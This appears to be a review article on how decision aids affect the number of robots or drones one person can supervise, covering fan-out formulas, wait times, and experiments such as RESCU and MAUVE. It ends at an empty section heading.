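# Decision aids and the number of robots one person can supervise: what human experiments show

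## Fan-out, waiting robots and what would count as an improvement

In supervisory control, a person (the operator) sets goals for largely self-running machines and steps in when needed, instead of steering them all the time. This frees enough attention for one operator to look after several robots at once. In this research, the robots are mostly drones, ground rovers and other uncrewed vehicles. Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can supervise effectively. Since the early 2000s, laboratories have tried to raise it with decision aids, which are software or displays that help the operator decide what to do, when, or for which robot. Aids range from a simple timeline or alarm to a planner that assigns work to a whole team. In most of the tests, volunteers used a simulator.

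In *FleetScape* (2026), Xu, Garcia and colleagues had six experienced drone pilots supervise simulated drones as they photographed five city-centre buildings for an inspection. The drones navigated along the walls on their own, but occasionally one lost its satellite position, stopped and waited. The pilot had to notice this, find the drone on a miniature city seen through a headset, fly it manually to open space and switch the autopilot back on. Meanwhile, the other drones kept flying, and any of them could stop too. One pilot described supervising a large fleet as "going through a checklist: 1-2-3, 1-2-3".

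### How long a robot can be left alone

A robot left to itself usually becomes less effective with time. For example, a simple robot that follows a compass heading makes good progress until it gets stuck at a tree. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich defined neglect time (NT) as the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a minimum acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is the time the operator then needs to restore the robot's performance. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divided IT into choosing a robot, recalling its situation, solving its problem and entering the command. They found that entering the command was a minor part of IT when the operator had several robots.

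The two times give the original formula for fan-out (FO):

FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a robot can run alone for 300 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of help. During those 300 seconds, the operator can help five other robots for 60 seconds each, so fan-out is 6.

The "+ 1" counts the robot that the operator is attending to, assuming that it keeps working in the meantime. A car moves while its driver steers, but a factory robot stands still during set-up. Olsen and Wood therefore preferred to divide activity time by interaction time. Activity time runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, so it includes any work the robot does while the operator is attending to it.

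### What waiting costs

The original formula describes an ideal operator. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, spelled out the assumptions behind it: robots need help one at a time and get it instantly, the operator never sits idle while a robot needs attention, and the operator always turns to the right robot. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped those assumptions and added wait time (WT):

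FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Cummings and Mitchell distinguished three delays. A stranded robot waits while the operator chooses a new route and acts on it, and interaction time (IT) already includes this delay. A second robot that gets stuck must wait until the operator is finished with the first. A robot may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. The last two delays make up wait time (WT). When they put waits measured in a four-aircraft simulator into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, and failing to notice was the largest source of delay.

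An aid can act on any of these delays, and can easily shorten one while lengthening another. An alarm should help the operator notice a stopped robot, but someone has to read the alarm. The robot from the earlier example shows the arithmetic:

| Situation | NT (s) | IT (s) | WT (s) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 300 | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Robots wait a minute for attention | 300 | 60 | 60 | 3.5 |
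| An aid cuts the wait to 20 seconds | 300 | 60 | 20 | 4.75 |
| The same aid adds 10 seconds to each interaction | 300 | 70 | 20 | 4.33 |

The aid is still worth having in the last row, but ten seconds of extra reading reduces the gain by a third. Forty extra seconds would bring fan-out back to 3.5.

Both formulas give upper bounds, and only for identical robots that work independently. Two robots pushing the same box need attention together, so the operator cannot leave one alone while helping the other. Cummings and Mitchell said their version was meant to set a limit, not to predict how many vehicles a given person could handle. Their formula also treats waiting roughly. It adds the time a robot spends queuing to the time each interaction takes, as though the operator had lost that time, even though the operator was busy with another robot.

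A different weakness of neglect time is that it depends on the operator as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood at first measured it without an operator, by placing simulated robots at random spots and timing them until they reached a goal or got stuck. The resulting times were too long, because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, or distrusted the robot and gave it only short tasks.

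Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, built a model that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the maximum fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that maximum as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new one came closer. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the better accuracy in a new test setting, and Perkins (2025), in the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reported it across three experiments. If the model is right, a display could raise fan-out without changing the robots by giving operators a more accurate idea of when they can leave a robot alone.

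### What operators know and how busy they are

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The most direct way to measure it is to stop the simulation and ask, a method called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Xu and colleagues froze each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots which buildings had drones working on them (perception), why particular drones had stopped (understanding) and how many were likely to stop within the next minute (anticipation). They scored the perception and understanding answers against the simulator's record.

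Ratings are an easier alternative. Xu and colleagues also asked pilots to rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention they had to spare and how much the task demanded, then added the first two ratings and subtracted the third. This score partly measures workload, because it drops whenever the task feels harder, even for a pilot who could still answer every question correctly.

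Workload is the demand on the operator. Researchers can ask operators to rate how demanding the work feels. Xu and colleagues used the Bedford scale, which leads pilots through yes-or-no questions about their spare mental capacity to a score from 1 to 10. Researchers can also add a secondary task, such as mental arithmetic or answering messages. If people do more of it while supervising the same robots equally well, the robots are taking less of their attention. A third measure is utilization, the share of time an operator spends busy. Cummings and Mitchell cited several studies in which performance suffered significantly when utilization exceeded 70 percent. Very low workload can also be unsafe, because bored operators miss things.

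How busy the operator is depends partly on the level of automation, meaning how much of the deciding and acting the software does. Two common arrangements are management by consent, in which the software proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees, and management by exception, in which it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time.

One display in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator recommended moving a deadline to relieve a coming rush of work, but the schedule stayed the same until the operator changed it. Another version of the simulator armed and fired the aircraft's weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

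Under management by consent, a robot may stand idle until a busy operator approves its plan, even if the plan is good. Management by exception avoids this wait, but a bad plan goes ahead if the operator is too busy to object. It can therefore save time but allow more errors, which the fan-out formula leaves out.

### What would show that an aid raises fan-out

Studies use three kinds of results as evidence of how many robots a person can handle, and these can conflict even within a single experiment.

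Fan-out can be computed from measured times. Xu and colleagues estimated that each drone needed help about once every 263 seconds and that an interaction took 24.8 seconds on average, weighted across quick relaunches, slower rescues and route changes. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gave a fan-out of 10.6 drones.

They then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The average drone covered 39.6, 38.2 and 32.1 inspection points respectively, or roughly 198, 382 and 482 for the whole fleet. Total output was still rising well past the computed fan-out of 10.6. But the buildings had only 532 points, so the number of points may have limited the largest fleet as much as the pilot's attention did. Awareness of the drones' condition, scored from 0 to 1, had already dropped from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10. Six pilots are too few to settle where the limit lies, but the case shows that 10.6 was a starting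 estimate and that "effectively" can mean different things.

An operator's average workload also doesn't show how often several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) used timings from single robots that practise tasks and occasionally need a person to rescue them. It calculated that ten such robots would occupy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages put no limit on how many alerts can occur at once or how long a robot may wait. Even if the operator is free for most of the hour, two robots can fail in the same minute, and one then has to wait.

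A more serious problem is that the times change with the number of robots. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people used 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. People with few robots gave them more attention than they needed, which shortened the measured neglect times. As a result, the original formula gave a higher fan-out when the measurements came from larger robot teams. The version with wait times was steadier, but its estimates, which were meant as an upper bound, fell below the four to six robots at which teams did best. None of the four methods compared in the paper predicted the observed figure consistently.

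The second sort of evidence is the observed team size at which performance peaks or levels off. Team size here means the number of robots an experimenter or employer assigns, which may well exceed fan-out. *HELP* (2026), for example, describes two people supervising twelve real robots, one taking over by remote control and the other resetting robots on the floor. The arrangement evidently works, but we can't tell from the staffing figure alone whether eight or sixteen robots would have gone better.

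Finding the peak requires running the task at many team sizes, with enough people at each to average out their differences. Olsen and Wood thought this too expensive for realistic tasks, which last from twenty minutes to several hours. The peak can also reflect a limit of the task rather than of the operator. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot adds nothing, however capable the operator is. Olsen and Goodrich called this task saturation.

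Olsen and Wood estimated fan-out by giving each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counting how many were active on average. With robots that planned their own way around obstacles, the average was 5.11. It was 3.97 when the experimenters shrank the display so that users had to scroll across the map. The robots were the same, so this is fairly good evidence that an interface can change fan-out. The weakness of this measure is that a robot can be active without doing anything useful.

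The third and most common sort of evidence is a better score with the aid at one fixed team size. It shows that the aid helps with that many robots. It leaves open whether the operator could now take on more. These invented scores show why:

| Robots | No aid | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| 6 | 50 | 58 | 52 |
| 8 | 48 | 56 | 60 |
| 10 | 44 | 52 | 57 |

Aid A might be a display that slightly improves every decision, and aid B an alarm that hardly matters until there are too many robots to watch. In an experiment with four robots, A would help and B would do nothing. But the best team size could still be six with A, as it was without an aid, and eight with B.

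Only an experiment that varies both the aid and the team size can distinguish these cases directly. It also has to include teams large enough that performance stops improving, both with and without the aid; otherwise it may miss the peak. An experiment with one team size can still help if it records interaction and waiting times, because those show which delay the aid shortened. However, calculating fan-out from those times has all the same problems with the formulas.

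### The objection to maximizing fan-out

A higher fan-out may not be desirable. Neglect time ends when a robot's performance falls to the lowest acceptable level, so an operator working at full fan-out lets every robot fall to that level before returning to it. With fewer robots, the operator could return sooner and keep each one working well above the minimum. The smaller team might then get more done in total. Nehme and Cummings pointed out that neither formula can account for this because neither includes a measure of what the whole team achieves.

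Whetten, Goodrich and Guo examined this further in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, with an experiment and a simulation. In the experiment, 48 people searched for simulated explosives, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Each person in a pair kept over 35 percent fewer robots active than a person working alone. People in pairs clearly had attention to spare, because in the harder version of the task, which added eight mine-sweeping robots to six that searched for bombs, they answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental strain.

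Sharing the robots lightened the load, but a pair found only about 30 mines between them, against 28 for one person alone. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small difference to the task, since the easy mines near the doorways soon ran out. Whatever the reason, the experiment does not show that the lighter load improved the work.

That second step comes from the simulation, which had no human participants. Simulated operators with about half their capacity free got more total work out of their robots than operators who used all of it, because they could return to a robot before its performance fell far. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20 percent deduction for communication, but an employer would have to weigh the extra output against a second salary. The comparison between busier and less busy operators is the stronger challenge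 to fan-out as a goal, though the simulation is highly simplified. It assumes that robots improve steadily while someone attends to them and decline steadily afterwards, and that operators make no mistakes and lose no time switching between robots. Whetten and colleagues acknowledged that the best amount of spare time would differ under other assumptions.

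## How performance changes as robots are added

To judge an aid, we need to know how operators manage without software to schedule their attention. Much of the evidence comes from a simulator called RESCU, the Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles. Crandall and Cummings used it for their twelve-person study. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011), Crandall, Cummings and colleagues analysed how another 16 people divided their attention.

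### The RESCU experiment

An operator in RESCU has eight minutes to get up to 22 tokens out of a building whose layout is unknown at the start. The operator selects a robot and drags a marker to a token, and the robot finds its own way there, adding to a shared map as it goes. To pick up the token, the operator has to find a particular city on a map of the United States. This stands in for the work of searching camera footage. The operator then sends the robot to one of two exits. A robot without a destination stands still, and any robot left inside when time runs out is lost. The scoring rule is simple:

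Score = tokens collected − robots lost

Each of the 16 participants practised three times and then ran the mission with two, four, six and eight robots, in an order that varied by participant. The average number of tokens peaked at about six robots, while losses rose with every increase in team size. The score was therefore highest with four to six robots, although a few participants could handle more.

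These 16 people were the unaided group in a 64-person experiment, which Crandall, Cummings and Nehme describe in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. Across all 64, tokens increased with each step up to six robots but did not differ reliably between six and eight. Losses followed the same pattern. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that extra robots stop helping after six, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

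The best team size also depends on the scoring rule, which subtracts one token for each robot lost. If losses didn't count, teams of six and eight robots would score about the same. If each loss subtracted ten tokens, a small team that rarely lost a robot would probably score highest. The rule also gives no extra credit for distant tokens. In the twelve-person study, teams of six or eight collected only about three more tokens than teams of two, but they collected more of them from deep inside the building.

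With eight robots, an operator could have left two outside and done about as well as with six, but only three of the 16 operators held robots back. On average, operators sent more than six robots into the building in the first minute, and in the last minute they had to turn many robots around before they reached a token. Operators with two robots also sent them in too late to fetch anything, but they usually got both out in time, while operators with eight often couldn't get them all out.

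So the losses came partly from operators misjudging how many robots they could use. Software that advised them to leave two robots outside might raise the eight-robot score to the six-robot level, but fan-out would still be six because operators would be no better at supervising a seventh robot.

Even the unaided group in RESCU had simple alerts. A yellow message appeared when a robot had no task, needed help picking up a token or was at risk of being left behind in the last minute. People still lost robots, and Crandall and Cummings found that some operators had misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long it would take to find a city on the map. A warning in the last minute also comes too late for a robot more than a minute from the exit. Any further aid in RESCU has to improve on these alerts, which is a harder test than comparing it with an interface that has none.

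### Why published limits range from one vehicle to more than a dozen

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared nine sets of results and took from each the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively. In every case, automation kept the vehicle stable and on its heading. The rest of the work varied:

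| Vehicles | Navigation | Mission decisions | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Software, with the operator's approval | Operator | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Operator | Software, with approval | 2 |
| Drones in a simulator | Software, with approval or a veto | Software, with approval | 4 |
| Combat drones | Software, with approval | Software, with approval | 4 |
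| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software, with approval | Software offers options or one proposal | 5 |
| Munitions that search for targets | Software alone | Software, with approval or a veto | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Software, with a veto | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Software alone | Software, with approval | 12 |

Operators generally handle more vehicles as software takes over more of the work, but automation doesn't explain the whole difference. The missiles and munitions fly fast and don't come back, which leaves little time to intervene. Their operators could handle more vehicles partly because each one required less work. The automation ratings are also approximate, since Cummings and colleagues assigned them after the fact. When Ruff and colleagues, whose work is among the nine, varied the automation within their experiments, operators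 of up to four drones did better when they approved each action than when they could only veto it.

"Effectively" is an even looser term. In most of these studies it meant that expert observers found the operator's performance acceptable. That is a reasonable way to judge a single system, but experts may disagree about what is acceptable, so limits set this way are hard to compare.

The missile figure is better supported. Cummings and Guerlain gave 42 US Navy personnel 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. The missiles flew themselves, and Cummings described the operator's job as monitoring them in flight and redirecting them when the combat situation changed. Participants also had secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, three measures of performance fell significantly, and so did situation awareness. Twelve was the largest number tested before the clear decline, so the true limit could be 13, 14 or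 15.

Cummings and Guerlain also proposed using the 70 percent threshold for busy time to predict the limit. For example, if each missile took up 5 percent of an operator's time, 14 missiles would reach the threshold. A designer using this rule could extrapolate from busy time measured with a few vehicles instead of testing every team size.

Extrapolating from busy time measured with two robots could mislead in RESCU. That time would include many needless changes to the robots' goals and routes, and averaging it over eight minutes would hide the rush in the last minute.

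The estimate of five combat drones came from a model that accounted for fuel use, missed targets and delays. It predicted that performance would be best with two to four drones and would decline significantly beyond about five. Five is therefore an estimate of how many drones an operator can cope with, and the lower range might be a better guide to how many to assign.

### One group of operators, several limits

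The same operators can also have widely different limits with the same aircraft. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military drone operators to watch for technical faults in simulated aircraft that flew themselves. At first, the operators could see only one aircraft at a time and compared its 13 readings with a paper checklist. Each check took five minutes, so a round of five aircraft took about 25 minutes. The operators were exhausted within an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

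The researchers then showed all the aircraft at once and marked any reading that was close to or outside its normal range. Operators noticed a fault in about five seconds on average, and they could watch ten aircraft as well as they could watch five. When a single status icon replaced the detailed readings for each aircraft, they could watch 15 to 17.

Finally, the researchers added graphs of how each reading had changed over time. Finding the cause of a fault had taken 13 minutes on average, but with the graphs it took less than five in 95 percent of cases. Operators did a more thorough job, but the number of aircraft they managed fell to about ten because they spent more of their time on diagnosis. The same five people tried each version in turn, at least a month apart, so practice may account for some of the earlier gains, but it is unlikely to explain this drop.

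Operating the cameras was much harder than checking for faults. Ten operators did well with two drones following the same vehicle as a pair, keeping the camera locked on it 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent with one drone. They then had three drones and three jobs: guarding a building, following a suspicious vehicle and scanning a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended.

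In another experiment, operators could manage three drones that all watched the same building, with tools that moved a camera automatically through a list of marked points. The operators missed only 3 percent of the vehicles going in or out. With four drones, some operators ignored one. Porat and colleagues put the limit for this kind of work at three and concluded that the tools had improved performance without raising the limit much. Even three seems too high if each drone has a different job.

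*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) describes a study in which 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated automated road vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry, England. They passed any vehicle that seemed to need manual control to a separate remote operator. Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants could cope with nine for a short time without a significant drop in performance. Stewart Birrell of Coventry University recommended five to keep the service efficient without overwhelming the supervisor.

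Operators in RESCU, who had to help their robots as well as watch them, managed four to six. People who only had to watch cars in traffic managed about the same number. This suggests that monitoring alone can use up most of a person's attention, and that helping robots was not the main limit in RESCU. The comparison is rough, because a car in traffic needs closer watching than a robot in an empty building.

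People with only three vehicles did worse in another way, often handing over a vehicle because they wrongly thought it needed help. This resembles the meddling in RESCU's two-robot teams. An aid that gives operators more information about a small fleet might give them more reasons to interfere.

### Where operators direct their attention

In larger teams, operators have more trouble choosing which robot to help. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot an operator should attend to next for the best final score. The more robots people had, the less often they chose that one. Yet their interactions were on average about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. The finding about choices depends on the simulation's accuracy, but it gives a clear reason to try software that selects the next robot, as Crandall and colleagues later did.

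Eye tracking can show in more detail what operators know about their robots. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) tested five military helicopter pilots in a simulator as they assigned tasks to a growing number of drones, up to seven. The pilots occasionally received an instruction to look at a particular drone. A pilot who has lost track of the drone has to search for it instead of looking straight at it.

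The median response time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. None of the differences was statistically significant, but Shillig and colleagues took the slower responses with three drones as a sign that pilots could keep track of far fewer drones than the five to seven the researchers had expected. That conclusion is based on seven responses, and pilots were nearly as fast with four drones as with two. The number of drones also rose during the session, so its effect is hard to separate from those of practice and fatigue.

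The pilots' mistakes are more informative than their times. When they looked at the wrong drone first, it tended to be one they had recently dealt with. If this holds up in a larger study, it would mean that helping one robot draws the operator's attention back to it and away from robots they haven't checked for a while.

A robot's activity also affects whether people look at it. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the eyes of 12 people as they watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots working in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. They scored each activity by dividing its share of the glances from one robot to the other by its share of the session. If gripping took up 10 percent of the session but drew 20 percent of those glances, it would score 2.

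Fine arm and hand movements scored above 1, meaning they drew more glances than their duration would predict, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. One participant got bored when a robot became stuck and started paying attention again only when it seemed to have found a new object. This is a problem for a supervisor because a robot that has stopped is often the one that needs help. Such lapses may partly explain why failing to notice that a robot needed attention caused the most delay in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator.

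People watching the same scene agreed fairly well about which actions drew their attention, but they agreed much less across scenes, so a display tuned to one job may not suit another. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have influenced where they looked. More importantly, the participants couldn't intervene. Operators who have to get stuck robots moving again have much more reason to watch them, so they may overlook stopped robots less often than these viewers did.

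## Timelines, workload warnings and what-if displays

If operators lose the most time on robots they haven't noticed, showing them what every robot is due to do next should help. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this idea in the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE), the four-aircraft simulator that Cummings and Mitchell used for their work on wait times. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account of the simulator.

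### Four aircraft and nineteen deadlines

In MAUVE, one person supervises four aircraft that have 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets. The aircraft fly their own routes, but the operator has to arm and fire the weapons during a fixed time slot at each target, with 10 seconds for arming and then 20 seconds for firing. Each action takes three to seven seconds. An aircraft that arrives early circles until its slot opens, and if the operator forgets about it, it keeps circling after the slot has closed. At some targets, the aircraft also spends 45 seconds after the strike taking images to assess the damage.

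The opening plan works if nothing changes, because each aircraft reaches every target 30 seconds early. But new targets and threats appear, commanders cancel targets or add damage assessments, and a fault may force an aircraft to return to base. The operator has to change routes or move targets between aircraft while answering a commander's questions in a chat window.

The operator can also ask the simulated commander to postpone a slot. The commander almost always agrees to a request made 15 minutes ahead and never to one made at the last moment. Each reply takes five seconds, and the operator can't make another request until it arrives. Postponing a slot can cause new problems, such as making the aircraft late for its next target.

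The researchers compared four displays:

| Display | Name in the studies | What the operator sees | Who arms and fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text table | Manual | Arrival times and slots as numbers | Operator |
| Plain timeline | Passive | The next 15 minutes as coloured bars, one row per aircraft | Operator |
| Timeline with warnings | Active | The same bars, with busy periods highlighted and delays suggested | Operator |
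| Timeline with management by exception | Superactive | The same bars, with a countdown before each action | Software, unless the operator objects within 30 seconds |

The text table and the plain timeline contain the same information. In the table, an operator might read that an aircraft will reach its target at 12:07:41 and that the firing period starts at 12:09:15, then work out that the aircraft will be about a minute and a half early. On the timeline, the operator can see that the aircraft will be early because the black mark for its arrival is to the left of the red block for firing. If the mark is to the right of the block, the aircraft will be too late.

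The warning software searched the schedule for clashes, meaning times when two or more aircraft would be arming, firing or assessing damage at once. It dimmed the rest of the timeline to make the clashes stand out and suggested which target to postpone. Postponing that target always removed the clash but sometimes created another one later.

Tulga and Sheridan had found that people plan less far ahead as they get busier, which was a good reason to expect the warnings about upcoming workload to help.

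### Lower scores with the warnings

Mitchell and colleagues recruited 12 people with military, piloting or drone experience and assigned three at random to each display. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions. One session had seven unexpected changes to the plan and the other had 13, some of them in groups of two or three within a minute. Each person received a score out of 1,000, gaining points for correct strikes and damage assessments and losing points for flying into enemy fire, returning late or striking a cancelled target.

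In the quieter session, the display made no significant difference to the score. In the busier one, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee reported in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, people with the warnings scored lowest, and significantly lower than people with the plain timeline (p = .027). If those two displays were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance in about 27 of every 1,000 such experiments.

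However, this comparison included six people, three with each display, so one unusually good or bad operator could account for much of the difference. Four displays also make six pairs, or 12 possible comparisons across the two sessions, so the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is well above 27 in 1,000.

The original report gives weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues found that the display's overall effect on the score was not significant at the usual .05 level (p = .076). In the busier session, they reported that the warning display was significantly worse than management by exception (p = .032), but reported no such difference from the plain timeline. Neither account shows any sign that the warnings helped. They may plausibly have done harm, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

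People using the text table scored better than the researchers expected, about the same as those with the plain timeline. But they had less attention to spare, and took significantly longer to answer the commander's questions than those with the plain timeline or the warnings. They also felt about equally loaded in both sessions, apparently because they had to keep scanning the table for changes even when little was happening. With a fifth aircraft, they would probably have struggled first, even though scores in the quieter session were similar across all the displays.

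### Why people kept asking for delays

Operators with the warnings asked for the most delays. Mitchell and colleagues watched them repeat a request until the commander agreed or time ran out. Ten refusals would take 50 seconds, longer than the 30 seconds available to arm and fire at a target.

Cummings and colleagues thought that people were trying to perfect the whole 15-minute schedule when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes, partly because of what the display made conspicuous. Clashes stood out because the software had dimmed everything else, but a clash only means that the operator will be busy. A late arrival is more serious because the aircraft will miss its target unless someone changes the plan. The timeline showed late arrivals only through the position of a small black mark.

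The display also didn't show how uncertain the warnings were. Predictions for the next five minutes were fairly reliable, while those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead often changed, but busy operators seemed to treat them all as equally likely. The display didn't show how a delay would affect the rest of the schedule either, so people could remove one clash and discover the consequences several minutes later.

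Cummings and colleagues suggested that these problems reinforced each other. Requesting delays took time, which made the operator busier. A busier operator relied more on the highlighted clashes, because they were easiest to see, and so requested more delays.

The waiting times fit this explanation. With the warnings, aircraft spent less time waiting while an operator worked on their problems than they did with the plain timeline. In the busier session, however, they spent longer waiting for an operator's attention, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = .074). The warnings may have made each problem quicker to solve while giving operators more problems to work on.

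Frequent requests for delays could be a result of poor performance as well as a cause, because an operator who has fallen behind needs more delays. The difference between displays was also only marginally significant. The observation that people persisted with hopeless requests supports the researchers' explanation better than the number of requests does, but the researchers developed that explanation after seeing the results.

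Even the plain timeline had a drawback, because making the schedule easier to read gave people less reason to look at the map on the other screen. Many people using a timeline, with or without warnings, rarely looked at the map. Some flew aircraft straight through areas where the enemy could fire on them. Others tried to fire when the timeline showed an open slot, but the aircraft was circling over the wrong target. People with the text table made this kind of mistake less often because they had to keep checking the clock, which was on the map screen.

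Some operators coped with overload by neglecting part of the fleet. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, compared the routes from two of the busier sessions. One operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Two cases are too few to support recommending a strategy, but they show that an operator responsible for four aircraft may actually be supervising fewer.

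The poor result with MAUVE's warnings counts against their particular design more than against management by consent, which Ruff and colleagues' findings favoured. The warnings required more than consent, because an operator who agreed with a suggestion still had to send a request, wait for the reply and perhaps try again. Ruff's results were also mixed. Cummings and Mitchell note that management by consent did best in one of Ruff's experiments and no better than the alternatives in a later one.

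### What the waiting times show

Cummings and Mitchell's three kinds of delay came from these same sessions. The correlations in the table are from Mitchell and colleagues:

| Delay | Average per session (s) | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is working on the aircraft's problem | 81.5 | −0.26 |
| The aircraft is queuing behind another | 35.0 | −0.59 |
| The operator has not noticed the problem | 263.7 | −0.89 |

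Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. The waiting they caused ranged from 10 seconds in one session to 831 in another. Queues and interactions were more frequent but usually ended quickly, while a forgotten aircraft could circle for minutes.

Some of the −0.89 correlation comes from how the researchers calculated the waits, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that failing to notice problems harms performance. They added 30 seconds of waiting for each missed target and 45 for each missed damage assessment, and the same misses also lowered the score. Waiting time and score would therefore be related even if waiting itself did no harm.

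The third category is also less precise than its name suggests. Mitchell and colleagues assumed that operators were attending to whichever aircraft they had selected. The researchers generally classed an aircraft's wait as a failure to notice if it needed help and was neither selected nor next in line. This could include an aircraft that an overloaded operator had deliberately given up on. An alarm could do little in that case, though it would help with a forgotten aircraft.

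The waits from the busier session also account for the 36 to 67 percent fall in predicted capacity that Cummings and Mitchell reported. They calculated the fall separately for each display, and it was smallest for management by exception.

Each of these percentages compares two calculations for the same people using the same display, so it does not measure the effect of an aid. In the earlier worked example, a one-minute wait cut fan-out from 6 to 3.5, a fall of 42 percent, even though the display did not change.

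To compare displays, we need the fan-out that remains once the waits are included, not the size of the fall. Suppose that including the waits lowers the fan-out from 12 to 6 for one display and from 6 to 4 for another. The second has the smaller fall, 33 percent against 50, but the operator can still handle two more aircraft with the first.

Cummings and Mitchell took that revised figure for the warning display as a sign that people were not effectively controlling even their four aircraft. The figure agrees with the low scores, but the two aren't independent evidence because both come from the same three people in the same sessions. No one in the experiment supervised three aircraft or five, so the calculated limits remain untested.

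Cummings and Mitchell concluded that waiting limits fan-out even in highly automated systems, and the 36 percent fall for management by exception supports this. When software fires the weapons, the operator still has to notice a new threat on an aircraft's route. It is less clear how long these delays would be for professionals. Mitchell and colleagues did not consider their participants experts. They thought more training might reduce the time lost to unnoticed problems, but still expected this to be the largest delay.

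### When the software fires unless told not to

People using management by exception had the highest average score, the shortest total waiting time and the best ratings for situation awareness, but their scores were not significantly higher than those of people using the text table or the plain timeline. Some reduction in waiting was inevitable because the software took over arming and firing, which operators with the other displays sometimes forgot.

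More surprisingly, people with management by exception answered the commander no faster than those with the text table, which suggests they had no more attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that keeping track of a mission took mental effort when the software was carrying out the main actions. If so, letting software do more of the work may not free enough attention for additional aircraft.

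Management by exception also carried a risk of striking friendly forces. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target with a red message and a sound, and the operator had to stop the attack. Across all the displays, operators struck eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier session. Those using management by exception made more of these mistakes than those with the plain timeline or the warnings.

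Cummings and Mitchell saw this as possible automation bias, a tendency to go along with software without looking for evidence that it is wrong. But automation bias can't explain the mistakes of people with the text table, who had to fire every weapon themselves and struck more forbidden targets than any other group. Mitchell and colleagues blamed those mistakes on the heavy workload and the routine way people worked through the table.

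With only eight mistakes, the differences between displays were far from significant (p = .878). Operators also had unequal opportunities to make them, because only someone who got an aircraft to a cancelled target could strike it by mistake. Good scheduling could therefore create more chances for this error. The experiment shows that a 30-second veto doesn't prevent every wrongful strike, but it doesn't establish that management by exception makes them more likely.

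With this display, operators correctly stopped an attack 13 times but used the veto button for only five of those. The other eight times, they removed the target from the aircraft's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues thought this showed a good understanding of the situation, because operators were correcting the plan rather than just reacting to a countdown. It also suggests that a safeguard may work better if it is part of how operators already change the plan.

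The scoring rule makes management by exception look safer than it may be. A wrongful strike lost the operator 45 points, the same number an average target earned, so one extra correct strike could cancel out an attack on friendly forces. That trade would be unacceptable in a real operation. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that management by exception might be unsuitable for releasing weapons, despite its higher scores, but could suit missions such as reconnaissance, where mistakes would do less damage.

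### Trying out a delay before requesting it

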